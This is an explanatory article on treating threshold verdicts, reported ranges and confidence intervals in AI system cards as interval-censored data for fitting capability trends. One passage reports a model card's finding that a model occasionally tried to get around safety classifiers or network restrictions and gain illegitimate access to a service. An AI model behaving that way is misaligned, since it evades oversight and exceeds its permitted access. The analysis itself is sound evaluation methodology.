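# Treating threshold verdicts and reported ranges in AI system cards as interval-censored data

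## What is a censored score, and why do system cards contain them?

A censored score is a test result that readers know only to within some limit. An AI developer may test a new model and obtain a number, but publish only a statement such as "below the 50% threshold". Such statements appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report evaluations and safety decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what these documents should disclose, lists "model card" and "safety card" as alternative names. Google splits the material between two documents. For Gemini 4, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the accompanying safety and security report (*Gemini 4 Argon*).

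Censoring matters most in the part of a system card on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for skills that could contribute to large-scale harm. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, these evaluations cover biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Much of the card covers other subjects, such as coding, honesty, political bias and the model's own welfare. The score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is often the percentage of questions or tasks that the model gets right. It is a proxy, because a high score on virology questions does not show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

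Developers usually compare the score with an evaluation threshold, a cut-off on that one test. Anthropic mostly sets this threshold at the performance of a reference person or at some notable absolute measure. On a virology test with images, it used the average of human experts, 22.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. The reader has both numbers, so nothing is censored. With a threshold verdict, the reader learns only whether the score was above or below the cut-off.

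A domain verdict is the developer's judgement on a whole risk area. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. No single test settles such a judgement, and Anthropic warned in the earlier card that reaching an evaluation threshold does not automatically mean a model has reached the capability level for that domain.

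A threshold verdict can depend on how the developer scores refusals. OpenAI uses 80% as an indicative threshold on a test of biological-risk knowledge. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the company's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on this test when refusals did not count as correct answers and 85.0% when they did. OpenAI calculates the second figure because safety training can make a model decline questions that it could have answered. Only the second figure is above the threshold, so if OpenAI had published just "above 80%", readers would have needed to know the scoring rule to interpret it.

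### Fitting a trend to scores

An analyst can estimate how fast models are improving by plotting the scores of successive models against their release dates and fitting a line. McCaslin and colleagues give this kind of forecasting as one reason to publish evaluation results, because outsiders can use them to predict dangerous capabilities and gain time to put safeguards in place.

The line gives a trend value, μ, for each release date. Models score above or below it, and the scatter, σ, is the standard deviation of their scores around the line. If σ is large, the release date does not predict a model's score very well.

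Percentages make an awkward vertical axis for a straight line, because the line will eventually run past 100%. A common remedy is the logit scale, which replaces a proportion p by

ln(p/(1−p)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of successes per failure. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which gives a logit of 1.386, and at 95% they are 19 to 1, which gives 2.944. Scores below 50% have negative logits. For example, 20% has a logit of −1.386. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so the 15 points from 80% to 95% cover more distance than the 30 points from 50% to 80%.

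Suppose a series of models starts at 50% and gains 1.386 logits a year. The odds then quadruple each year, and the trend value rises from 50% to 80%, then 94.1%, then 98.5%. A straight line on the percentage scale with the same first step would reach 110% in the second year. The logit curve cannot produce an impossible score, but an analyst should check the assumption that progress on a given test follows it.

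The scores also have to be comparable. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a test named World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that the first figure came from a run with web search switched on, while the models in the comparison had worked without it. Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 (a version saved during training) achieved on each automated biology test. An analyst who mixes these best-of-several scores with single-version scores will measure differences in procedure as well as capability.

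Verdicts are also hard to plot, because a verdict such as "below 50%" doesn't give an exact score. Leaving the model out is easy, but it can discard evidence needed to estimate the trend. If the early models in a series all scored "below 20%" and only the later ones have published numbers, a line fitted only to those numbers could overestimate the early models' scores.

How much an analyst fitting a trend can learn from a verdict depends largely on where the line would run without it. Suppose a system card reports only that a model scored below 50%. If the other models' scores put the trend at 37% on that model's release date, the verdict is unsurprising and should move the line very little. If they put it at 80%, either the trend is too high at that date or the model fell well short of it. Econometricians have regression methods for weighing such evidence, including the Tobit model and interval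 regression, which accept ranges alongside exact scores.

### Three ways to censor one score

Suppose a model scores 37% on a test, and only the developer knows this number. We call this the unreported score, y*. What the public knows about y* depends on the sentence the developer chooses to publish.

If the developer writes "below 50%", the score is left-censored, because the true value lies somewhere to the left of 50% on the number line. A score reported as "above 30%" is right-censored, since the true value lies to the right of 30%. A score reported as "between 30% and 40%" is interval-censored, with a bound on each side.

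| Published statement | Kind of censoring | Possible values of y* | The same range in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "below 50%" | left | 0% to 50% | below 0 |
| "above 30%" | right | 30% to 100% | above −0.847 |
| "between 30% and 40%" | interval | 30% to 40% | −0.847 to −0.405 |

All three statements are true, because the true score, −0.532 in logits, lies inside every range, but they differ in how much they exclude. The last leaves a range of ten percentage points. "Above 30%" leaves seventy, and a reader who had only that statement could not tell the model from one that gets nearly everything right. On the logit scale, the one-sided ranges extend to infinity in one direction, so it may not make sense to look for their "middle".

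Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same situation. If a patient leaves a study alive at 75, the researchers know only that the patient's age at death will be at least 75. Dropping the patient would waste this information, and recording a death at 75 would be false. Much the same arithmetic applies to system cards, but the developer usually has the exact score on file, whereas the patient's age at death does not exist yet when the study ends.

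Censoring is easy to confuse with truncation, in which a case never appears in the data. If a developer tests six models but publishes cards only for the four that score below 50%, an outsider sees four scores, perhaps all exact, and cannot tell that any are missing. A trend fitted to those four will tend to be too low. If the developer had also published cards for the other two with the verdict "above 50%", those scores would be right-censored, and an analyst would know that they exist and that they exceed 50%.

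A missing value differs from a censored one because the analyst has no statement about the result, though they know that the model exists and may know that the developer ran the test. The analyst can write a missing percentage score as an interval from 0% to 100%, but this interval rules nothing out, so it is less informative than even a weak verdict.

### Why developers publish verdicts

System cards contain censored scores partly because of what the tests are for. Many leading developers have written safety policies that commit them to protective measures once a model becomes capable enough. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies provide for evaluations of whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, and for tighter security and deployment measures if it is. These developers therefore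 need a yes-or-no answer. If the cut-off is 50%, scores of 12% and 37% lead to the same action, although they are very different results to someone fitting a trend.

The tests are designed for this use. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, on which a poor result shows that a model lacks a capability of concern, from rule-in evaluations, on which a good result is evidence that the model has it. Most of its tests are rule-out evaluations. If a model passes one, that test can no longer show that the model is safe, but the pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Some tests, such as Anthropic's long virology tasks, have both a rule-out and a rule-in cut-off, and a score between the two calls for more testing. OpenAI also organises its evidence by decision. The contents page of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the biological evaluations under the capability level they help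 to assess, High or Critical.

Developers can still publish the exact score. Anthropic and OpenAI often print exact scores beside their thresholds, and a bare verdict would not satisfy the checklist of McCaslin and colleagues, which calls for representative statistics such as a mean or a maximum, along with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. But the yes-or-no purpose makes a verdict feel like a complete answer to the person writing the card. thezvi quotes an example from Google's model card for Gemini 4 that did not reassure him: the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "satisfied required launch thresholds".

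Secrecy is another reason, and in some areas a good one. The clearest case is nuclear risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks but, according to the Claude Opus 4.5 card, shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect sensitive information. Anthropic therefore has only a coarse version of the results, and it publishes none of them, so the value is missing for outside analysts.

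The case for withholding a percentage is weaker in biology than it may look. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which major AI developers share safety knowledge, has proposed three tiers of disclosure: to the public, to trusted networks, and to a few parties in private. The tiers address the worry that a report could give someone dangerous information, or merely draw the wrong person's attention to a possibility. Its *Issue Brief* places a model's benchmark accuracy and general risk level in the public tier. It mostly reserves the smaller circles for details about threats, methods and exploitable weaknesses. An ordinary score of 37% therefore seems publishable under this guidance.

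When a model has crossed a capability threshold, however, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level. It also notes that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim. A developer who followed both ideas would tend to give numbers for weak models and verdicts for strong ones, and this selective reporting can distort a trend. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the card. This would help readers trust the verdict, but they still wouldn't know the score.

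Finally, a test score no longer distinguishes between models when they all fail every task or all pass every task. Anthropic describes a test in which a model must design DNA fragments that can be assembled into a virus and also evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Each model managed one or the other, but none managed both with the same design, so they all score at the floor on the full criterion, although some are presumably nearer to success than others. At the opposite end, OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* card calls the company's standard test for disallowed content "relatively saturated", since recent models perform almost perfectly on it, and adds that it no longer gives a useful signal of small changes. That test measures whether a model refuses improper requests, which is not a dangerous capability, but a biology or cyber test can saturate in the same way.

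When a model scores at the floor or ceiling of a test, the developer may well publish the exact score, but readers still can't tell how far the model's ability extends beyond the test's range. A model that solves 20 tasks out of 20 scores 100%, which has no finite value on the logit scale, and a much stronger model would get the same score. An analyst can reasonably treat such a result as right-censored, because the model's ability is at least high enough to clear the test but has no known upper bound.

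## How is each kind of statement in a system card turned into an interval?

To use a verdict in a regression, an analyst writes its range as a lower limit L and an upper limit U. This is easy for "below 50%", but many statements in system cards are harder to convert. A developer may set a threshold for the average of several runs and then report only the best run, or state that a model fell short of a threshold without giving the threshold's value. Two analysts could code such a statement differently, so it helps to settle the procedure before reading the cards.

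### A coding procedure

These steps cover most statements about a single test:

1. Record the test and the model, with their versions. A developer may change the questions, leave some out, or test an unreleased snapshot.
2. Identify the statistic, such as the mean, the median or the best run, and the number of runs.
3. Find the evaluation threshold as a number. Check that it applies to the same statistic and the same version of the test.
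4. Write L and U. Start from the widest range that the scale allows, such as 0% to 100% for a pass rate, and move only the limit that the statement supports.
5. Note whether each limit is itself a possible score.
6. Look for other published facts about the same statistic that narrow the interval, and keep the original sentence so that someone else can check the coding.

In the standard notation for step 5, a square bracket marks a limit that belongs to the interval and a round bracket marks one that doesn't. The interval (80%, 100%] covers every score above 80%, up to and including 100%. If passing requires a score above 80%, a failing model may have scored exactly 80%, so a fail gives [0%, 80%]. The distinction hardly matters on a test with many possible scores, but it can matter for counts. With 12 problems, "at least 9 solved" and "more than 9 solved" differ by a whole problem, or 8.3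 percentage points.

If the developer prints the score itself, the analyst should enter the score and keep the verdict only as a check. A printed score is also a narrow interval, since a rounded 0.77 could stand for anything from 0.765 up to 0.775, but the rounding is usually negligible compared with the variation between models.

### Three zones on one test

In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic sorts scores on its two long virology tasks into three zones: below 50%, 50% to 80% inclusive, and above 80%.

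| Zone | Interval for y* | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Below the rule-out cut-off | [0%, 50%) | below 0 |
| Middle zone | [50%, 80%] | 0 to 1.386 |
| Above the rule-in cut-off | (80%, 100%] | above 1.386 |

Only the middle zone has two finite limits on the logit scale, so a developer who announced just the zone would usually give outsiders more information if it were the middle one than if it were either of the other two.

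Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 on the first task and 0.912 on the second, so an analyst can enter both scores directly. Anthropic also says these scores exceed the 0.89 and 0.88 of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.845 is less than 0.89. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, published three months later, gives the same scores for both models on the first task, which suggests that the mistake was in the comparison. If Anthropic had published only the comparison, an analyst would have recorded the first score as (0.89, 1], which excludes the true score. Comparisons with other models can provide useful limits, but an analyst should check them against later cards where possible.

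The two scores also have different labels. The first is a "max of 5", which normally means the best score in five attempts, and the second is a "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. These are equivalent if each attempt either passes or fails, but can differ if an attempt can earn partial credit. The Opus 4.6 card labels both tasks "max of 5".

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the first task, which Anthropic describes as "at" the threshold of 0.8. The company says in its summary that the model crossed or met the thresholds on all but one of the tests in this group. An analyst with only the summary would write [80%, 100%], which again excludes the real score, though by only one percentage point. The analyst can guard against this by treating words such as "at", "met" and "roughly reached" as rounding. A score that rounds to 0.8 lies between 0.75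 and 0.85, so the lower limit for "crossed or met" becomes 75%.

### Means, medians and best runs

A model can do well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next, so developers often run a test several times. The best run is never lower than the mean or the median. A verdict on the mean can therefore limit the best run, and the reverse, but only in one direction. If c is the threshold:

| Verdict | What follows for the mean | What follows for the best run |
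|---|---|---|
| Best run below c | below c | below c |
| Best run above c | nothing | above c |
| Mean below c | below c | nothing |
| Mean above c | above c | above c |

The same rules apply to the median as to the mean. An analyst should use one statistic for the whole trend, and the mean is usually a better choice than the best run, which tends to rise with the number of attempts.

The Opus 4.5 card contains several statements of this kind, most about tests of AI research skills. The kernels task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster, the quadruped tasks are to train a controller for a four-legged robot, and the text-based task is to write software that helps a weaker model perform better. The table shows how an analyst might code Anthropic's statements as intervals.

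| Test | Reported result | Statistic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | mean above 100×, best 252.42× | mean speedup | (100, 252.42] |
| Quadruped, no hyperparameters | median above 12, best 19.48 | median score | (12, 19.48] |
| Quadruped, no reward function | median above 12, best 19.16 | median score | (12, 19.16] |
| Text-based task | mean below 0.9, best 0.975 | mean score | [0, 0.9] |
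| Hard coding problems | 21 of 45 solved; threshold 50% | mean pass rate | 46.7%, exact |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.604; threshold 0.6 | weighted average | 0.604, exact |
| Computational biology | 3 of 6 lower thresholds crossed | six separate scores | no numerical interval |

The kernels result is a good example of step 6. The statement "the mean exceeded 100×" gives only a lower limit, but the best run reached 252.42×, and the mean can't be higher than that. Because a speedup isn't a percentage, an analyst would use natural logarithms instead of logits, which gives an interval of 4.61 to 5.53. This interval is still fairly wide in practice, because the mean could be above or below 200×, the speedup that Anthropic estimates represents about eight hours of human effort.

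On the text-based task, the best run's score of 0.975 tells us almost nothing more about the mean. The mean can't exceed the best score, but it already has a tighter upper limit. If there were 30 runs and none scored below zero, the best run would guarantee only that the mean is at least 0.0325. Entering 0.975 as the model's score would look precise but would describe only one run.

In the next card, Claude Opus 4.6 also had a best run of 0.975 on the text-based task, but this time Anthropic reports that the mean was above 0.9. The interval for the mean is therefore (0.9, 0.975], which is narrow enough to be nearly as useful as an exact score. A trend through the best runs would show no progress between the two models, even though the mean must have risen.

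On the kernels task, Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and prompts) and 427× with an experimental one. Opus 4.5 reached 252.42×, so whether Opus 4.6 scored lower or much higher depends on the scaffold. Anthropic reports that the mean exceeded 100× but doesn't name the scaffold in that sentence. The chart beside it shows only standard-scaffold runs, so (100, 190] is the more likely interval for the mean, and (100, 427] is the more cautious one.

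Some results have units or directions that are easy to confuse. For the quadruped tasks, Anthropic describes the threshold as 1 after normalisation but prints the best scores on the original scale, where the threshold is 12. Writing (1, 19.48] would mix the two scales. On the hard variant of a forecasting task, the best run of Opus 4.5 had an error of 5.71, which is worse than the human baseline of 5.3. Anthropic converts errors to scores with the formula exp(−error/30), which gives 0.827 for the model and 0.838 for the baseline. This reverses the order, so a verdict of "above 5.3" would be right-censored as an error but left-censored as a score.

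In other cases it is unclear which statistic was reported. On a task about speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic sets a threshold of 4× for the average score and reports that Opus 4.5 achieved 16.53×. If 16.53× is the average, it is an exact score. If it is the best run, the average could be anywhere from just above zero to 16.53×. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 card that it reports the maximum in most of these evaluations, so the cautious coding is (0, 16.53].

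The highest score across snapshots is coded like the best run. Anthropic reported 0.845 for Opus 4.5 on the first virology task, which is the exact score of the best snapshot. The released model was among the snapshots tested, so its score is at most 0.845 and its interval is [0%, 84.5%]. An analyst could reasonably fit a trend to either score, and the coding depends on which one they choose.

### Success in at least one attempt

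Cyber evaluations often use an extreme version of best-run reporting. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once is 18% in 10 attempts, 78% in 75 and 98% in 200. Its score would rise steeply with the number of attempts, even though the model is the same.

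This matters for Google's results because the number of attempts varies between models. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, and two Gemini 2.0 models had between 10 and 30. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools. Google says in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that these differences prevent a strict comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, where solving a challenge means succeeding at least once in 75 attempts. That score is exact, but the average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 1.2% to 91.7%. It would be 1.2%, or 11/(12 × 75), if the model succeeded only once on each solved challenge, and 91.7%, or 11/12, if it succeeded on every attempt at those challenges. An analyst can't narrow this range by solving the formula for p, because p varies with the difficulty of each challenge.

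On a newer set of 13 harder challenges, Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish. The two statistics agree here because a model with no successes has an average success rate of zero.

The count of 11 also includes two challenges on which Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts judged from the transcripts that it could probably have solved both in the intended way. An analyst could enter 9 to count only intended solutions, or [9, 11] to allow for either view.

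### Verdicts without a numerical threshold

Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people several hours each. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* describes the aggregate score as "substantially below the alert threshold", the level at which the company would look more closely at whether the model had reached a dangerous capability. Neither the text nor the chart caption gives this threshold as a number. The analyst therefore knows only that y* is less than some unknown value, which gives no numerical interval. The correct entry is a missing score, with a note that a verdict exists.

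An analyst can sometimes put limits on an unstated threshold if a developer gives exact scores as well as verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's 11 out of 12 on the hard cyber challenges put it above Google's alert threshold for cyber, so that threshold can't be higher than 11. On RE-Bench, the model fell below the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than the model's aggregate score, but that score is unknown and the verdict therefore gives no numerical limit.

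Even if Google published the RE-Bench threshold, the statistic would need a note explaining that it combines best-of-16 results with an average. Google used five of the seven tasks, because the other two require internet access. For most tasks, it drew repeated samples of 16 runs from a pool of 24 and took the highest score in each sample. For one task, it used the mean, because the model can't see its own scores and so can't pick its best attempt.

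The computational biology tests in the Opus 4.5 card have a similar gap. Anthropic reports that the model crossed the lower thresholds on three of six tasks, but doesn't give the thresholds in the text or name the three tasks, so an analyst can't write an interval for any of the six scores. The count is exact, and Opus 4.6 later crossed all six thresholds. But the rise from three to six could reflect a large improvement or three small ones, depending on how far Opus 4.5 was from each threshold.

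Some thresholds combine several tests. On a set of four biology benchmarks, Anthropic considers the threshold reached only if a model performs at or above human level on all four. The company prints all four scores and names the one that fell short. If it had reported only "threshold not reached", readers would have known that at least one score was below human level, but not which one, so it would have been wrong to mark all four as below.

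A threshold may also apply to only part of a test. In one bioinformatics evaluation, the human baseline of 0.623 comes from a subset of the tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 0.737 on the full evaluation and 0.732 on that subset. If the card had reported only that the model beat the human baseline, the interval [0.623, 1] would have applied to the subset score.

### Adverbs

Developers don't use words like "substantially" consistently enough for an analyst to convert them into numbers. For example, an analyst has no good basis for reading "substantially" in Google's RE-Bench verdict as at least ten percentage points.

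Readers can often check this in Anthropic's cards, which tend to have numbers beside the adverbs. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic uses "just below" for a gap of 3.3 percentage points on the hard coding problems, and "narrowly surpassing" for a gap of 0.4 points on the second AI research suite. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses "well above" for a gap of 26 points on a virology test with images. It uses the same phrase for the mean on the text-based task, where the gap can be at most 7.5 points because the best run was 0.975. Perhaps the writers were thinking of something closer to logits, in which a gap near the top of the scale counts for more, but readers can't tell.

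An adverb such as "substantially" can still be useful after the analysis. If the developer said a model was substantially below a threshold but the fitted trend puts it just under, the analyst has a reason to recheck the coding. An analyst who wants to give "substantially" a number can separately test how much the result depends on that number, and should report it as an assumption.

### Reading values off charts

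Developers sometimes show a score or threshold only in a chart. The chart with Google's RE-Bench verdict has a bar for each model on each task, so an analyst may be able to recover the task scores from it, but not the alert threshold.

The analyst reads a bar by finding the pixel positions of two labelled points on the axis and interpolating. Suppose 0 is at row 400 of the image, 1 is at row 100, and the top of the bar is at row 262. The bar is 138 pixels high out of a possible 300, which gives a score of 0.46. If the reading could be wrong by two pixels, the score lies between about 0.453 and 0.467. That interval is narrow enough to treat as an exact score in most trends. On a logarithmic axis, the analyst interpolates between the logarithms of the labels. The whiskers around a bar usually represent sampling uncertainty, which is different from the limits of a verdict.

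Counts are easier to read from a chart, since the bar must stop at a whole number. Anthropic's chart for the web-hacking challenges shows how many Opus 4.5 solved "out of 13 total". Neighbouring counts are 7.7 percentage points apart, so a rough reading of the bar is enough to identify the count.

However, Anthropic describes this set as containing 15 challenges, while the chart has 13. The Opus 4.6 card has the same discrepancy, describing 15 challenges but giving the result as 13 out of 13. If the total is 13, the model is at the ceiling and an analyst might treat its ability as right-censored, but if the total is 15, the model scored 86.7%, which is an ordinary exact score. Anthropic probably ran 13 challenges, but an analyst should record both totals.

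A chart can also supply a missing threshold. On one biological prediction test in the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic sets the cut-off at the score of an existing computer program. The text doesn't give that score, but a dashed line marks it on the chart. The caption to the computational biology chart for Opus 4.5 refers to a "rule-out bar". If an analyst can read the bar's height for each task, they can turn the three-of-six verdict into six usable intervals.

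### Statements from 2026 cards

Anthropic was still publishing numerical evaluation thresholds in May 2026, but it calls them "benchmarks of notable capability" in the Opus 4.8 card, so an analyst who searched only for the word "threshold" could miss them. Also in 2026, OpenAI applied its 80% indicative threshold for biological-risk knowledge to GPT-Rosalind-6.

The next table codes statements from three of Anthropic's 2026 cards. The third column shows what an analyst could write if the exact score were not available.

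| Model and date | Reported verdict | Interval from the verdict | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | hard coding problems: at most 22.5 of 45 on average | [0, 22.5] | 21.24 |
| Opus 4.6, February | AI research suite 2: above 0.6 | (0.6, 1] | 0.6124 |
| Opus 4.8, May | first virology task: not above 0.80 | [0, 0.80] | 0.77 |
| Opus 4.8, May | second virology task: above 0.80 | (0.80, 1] | 0.89 |
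| Opus 4.8, May | virology test with images: at least 0.221 | [0.221, 1] | 0.470 |
| Opus 4.8, May | RNA design: mean not above the 75th human percentile | [0, 75], in percentiles | no percentile |
| Opus 5, July | attempts to get around restrictions: fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | (0%, 0.01%) | none |
| Opus 5, July | influence operations: "well below the capability needed" | none | none |

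On the virology test with images, an exact score is much more informative than a verdict. Anthropic gives 0.470 for Opus 4.8, 0.5 for Opus 4.7 and 0.574 for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. All three are above the expert average of 0.221, as were the earlier Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With verdicts alone, all five models would have the same interval, and an analyst could not tell whether scores were rising.

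Along with the change of name, the Opus 4.8 card dropped the 50% cut-off for the virology tasks and kept only the 80% one. Under the three-zone rule, a bare verdict on the first task would have given the interval [50%, 80%]. It would now give [0%, 80%], which is more than twice as wide, although the test and the score of 77% are the same.

Developers can change a threshold as well as remove it. In one trial, biologists worked with a model's help and graders counted critical failures out of 18, so fewer failures meant a more capable model. Anthropic set the threshold at fewer than 4.5 failures for Opus 4.5 and fewer than 1.8 for Opus 4.6. The same verdict, "threshold not reached", would have meant [4.5, 18] for Opus 4.5 in November and [1.8, 18] for Opus 4.6 in February. An analyst who applied the old threshold to Opus 4.6 could write an interval that excludes the true value.

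The exact figures from this trial changed too. In the first card, the group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures and a score of 0.668. In the second, Anthropic gives 5.6 and 0.61 for the same model. The Opus 4.5 trial also allowed four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 trial allowed three. The analyst should therefore record which card each number comes from, as well as which model it describes.

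On the first virology task, the reported scores fall from 0.845 for Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Opus 4.6 and 0.77 for Opus 4.8. Part of the fall may come from the choice of model version. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports each model's highest score across snapshots. In the Opus 4.8 card, it uses the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it states otherwise.

The number of runs can be uncertain even when a developer seems to give it. Anthropic describes the threshold for the hard coding problems as an average over 10 trials. Such an average can have at most one decimal place, since the model solves a whole number of problems in each trial. The reported average for Opus 4.6 is 21.24, so Anthropic probably used a different number of trials.

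Sometimes an analyst can derive a score that a developer leaves out. For each virology task in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic prints two component scores and an end-to-end score. On the first task, the components are 0.88 and 0.87, and their product rounds to 0.77, the end-to-end score. The product also matches on the second task, and on both tasks for Claude Mythos Preview. If a later card gave only the component scores, an analyst could multiply them to get a narrow interval. This rule is inferred from four cases, so the analyst should mark the interval as derived.

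A printed score may also be only a lower limit on what a model achieved. On a test of DNA design, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded for none of 10 pathogens and Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven. Anthropic believes the automated grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the safest coding for its zero is [0, 10], the same as for a missing score.

The RNA design result is a verdict on a percentile scale. Anthropic compares the model's mean performance with that of 57 people but doesn't give the score at the 75th percentile in the text. An analyst can therefore use [0, 75] in a trend of human percentiles but can't combine it with raw scores. On the prediction part of the same test, Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th percentile, which gives (90, 100].

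In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a rate of "fewer than 0.01%" for attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. Some cases occurred, so the rate is above zero. On the logit scale, the interval runs from −∞ to −9.21. This rate measures behaviour, so it would need a separate trend from tests of capability.

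The same card has a verdict on whether Opus 5 could run an influence operation by itself. Anthropic states that a version without safeguards remained "well below the capability needed", but gives no score or cut-off. The statement is therefore coded as a missing score, as is Google's remark that red-teaming results for Gemini 4 satisfied its launch thresholds. Both sentences are kept on file in case the developers later publish the numbers.

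## Is a reported range a censoring interval or a measure of uncertainty?

If a system card gives a result as "30% to 40%", the developer may have measured a score somewhere in that band and withheld the number. Or the developer may have measured 35% and be describing how far off that figure could be. The two statements look the same on the page, but they belong in different parts of a regression. Five kinds of range are easy to confuse:

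| Published statement | Kind of range | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| "between 30% and 40%" | band containing the score | limits of 30% and 40% |
| "37%" | rounding | limits of 36.5% and 37.5%, or just 37% |
| "37% (95% confidence interval 28% to 46%)" | confidence interval | 37%, with an error variance |
| "33% to 41% over five runs" | spread over repeated runs | the mean of the runs, with an error variance |
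| "37%, or 52% if refusals count as correct" | spread over scoring rules | one score, under the same rule for every model |

Only the band and the rounded number are censored, because in both cases the measured score is certain to lie inside the limits.

The spread over repeated runs is a poor substitute for such limits, because it grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the lowest and the highest averages 2.3 standard deviations for five runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Meanwhile, the mean becomes more precise, because its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. An analyst who codes the spread as limits therefore penalises developers for testing more thoroughly. The one exception is a card that gives the lowest and highest scores but not the mean, because the mean must lie between them.

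### Confidence intervals as hard limits

METR's time horizons are a good test case, because METR reports them with several kinds of range. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times people on the tasks, runs the AI model six times on each one, and fits a curve for the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

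ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time and p is the chance of success. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). It is an estimate read off a fitted curve, and a different set of tasks would have given a different number.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 11.3 hours under its standard method, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Because the estimate is rounded, the unrounded value lies between 11.25 and 11.35 hours, a range of six minutes. The confidence interval is 35 hours wide, but it describes how far the estimate may be from the model's true horizon and adds no uncertainty about what METR's estimate was.

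The wording of a range doesn't always make clear whether it is a censoring interval or a measure of uncertainty. METR described an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as having a horizon "between 75m and 350m (point estimate 2h42m)". A reader who saw only the range would probably code it as a censoring interval. They could still recover the point estimate, because the range is symmetric around it on a logarithmic scale, and the square root of 75 × 350 is 162 minutes, or 2 hours 42 minutes. This method doesn't work for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the same calculation gives 18.7 hours.

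Suppose an analyst codes these three confidence intervals as hard limits and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. METR changed its task suite after the first estimate, so the series is only an illustration.

| Model | Date | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
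| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

An ordinary least-squares line through the three estimates gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the ranges are treated as hard limits, there is no single best line, because any line that passes through all three intervals fits perfectly, with zero scatter. These lines range from a slight decline to a doubling every six weeks. Treating the ranges this way discards the estimates, which were the most informative part of the data.

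Hard limits also make the regression treat any value outside the interval as impossible, yet about one 95% confidence interval in 20 will miss the true value. In a series of 20 models, there is a 64% chance of at least one miss if the errors are independent.

A better approach is to enter the estimate as an exact score and give it extra variance. If s is the standard error of one model's estimate, the variance around the trend for that model becomes

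σ² + s².

For a 95% confidence interval, s is roughly the interval's width on the fitting scale divided by 3.92. In doublings, this gives 0.57 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. If σ is 0.5 doublings, Opus 4.6 gets about half the weight of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The formula for s is only approximate for an interval as lopsided as Opus 4.6's, but METR publishes its raw data, so an analyst can calculate the uncertainty more carefully.

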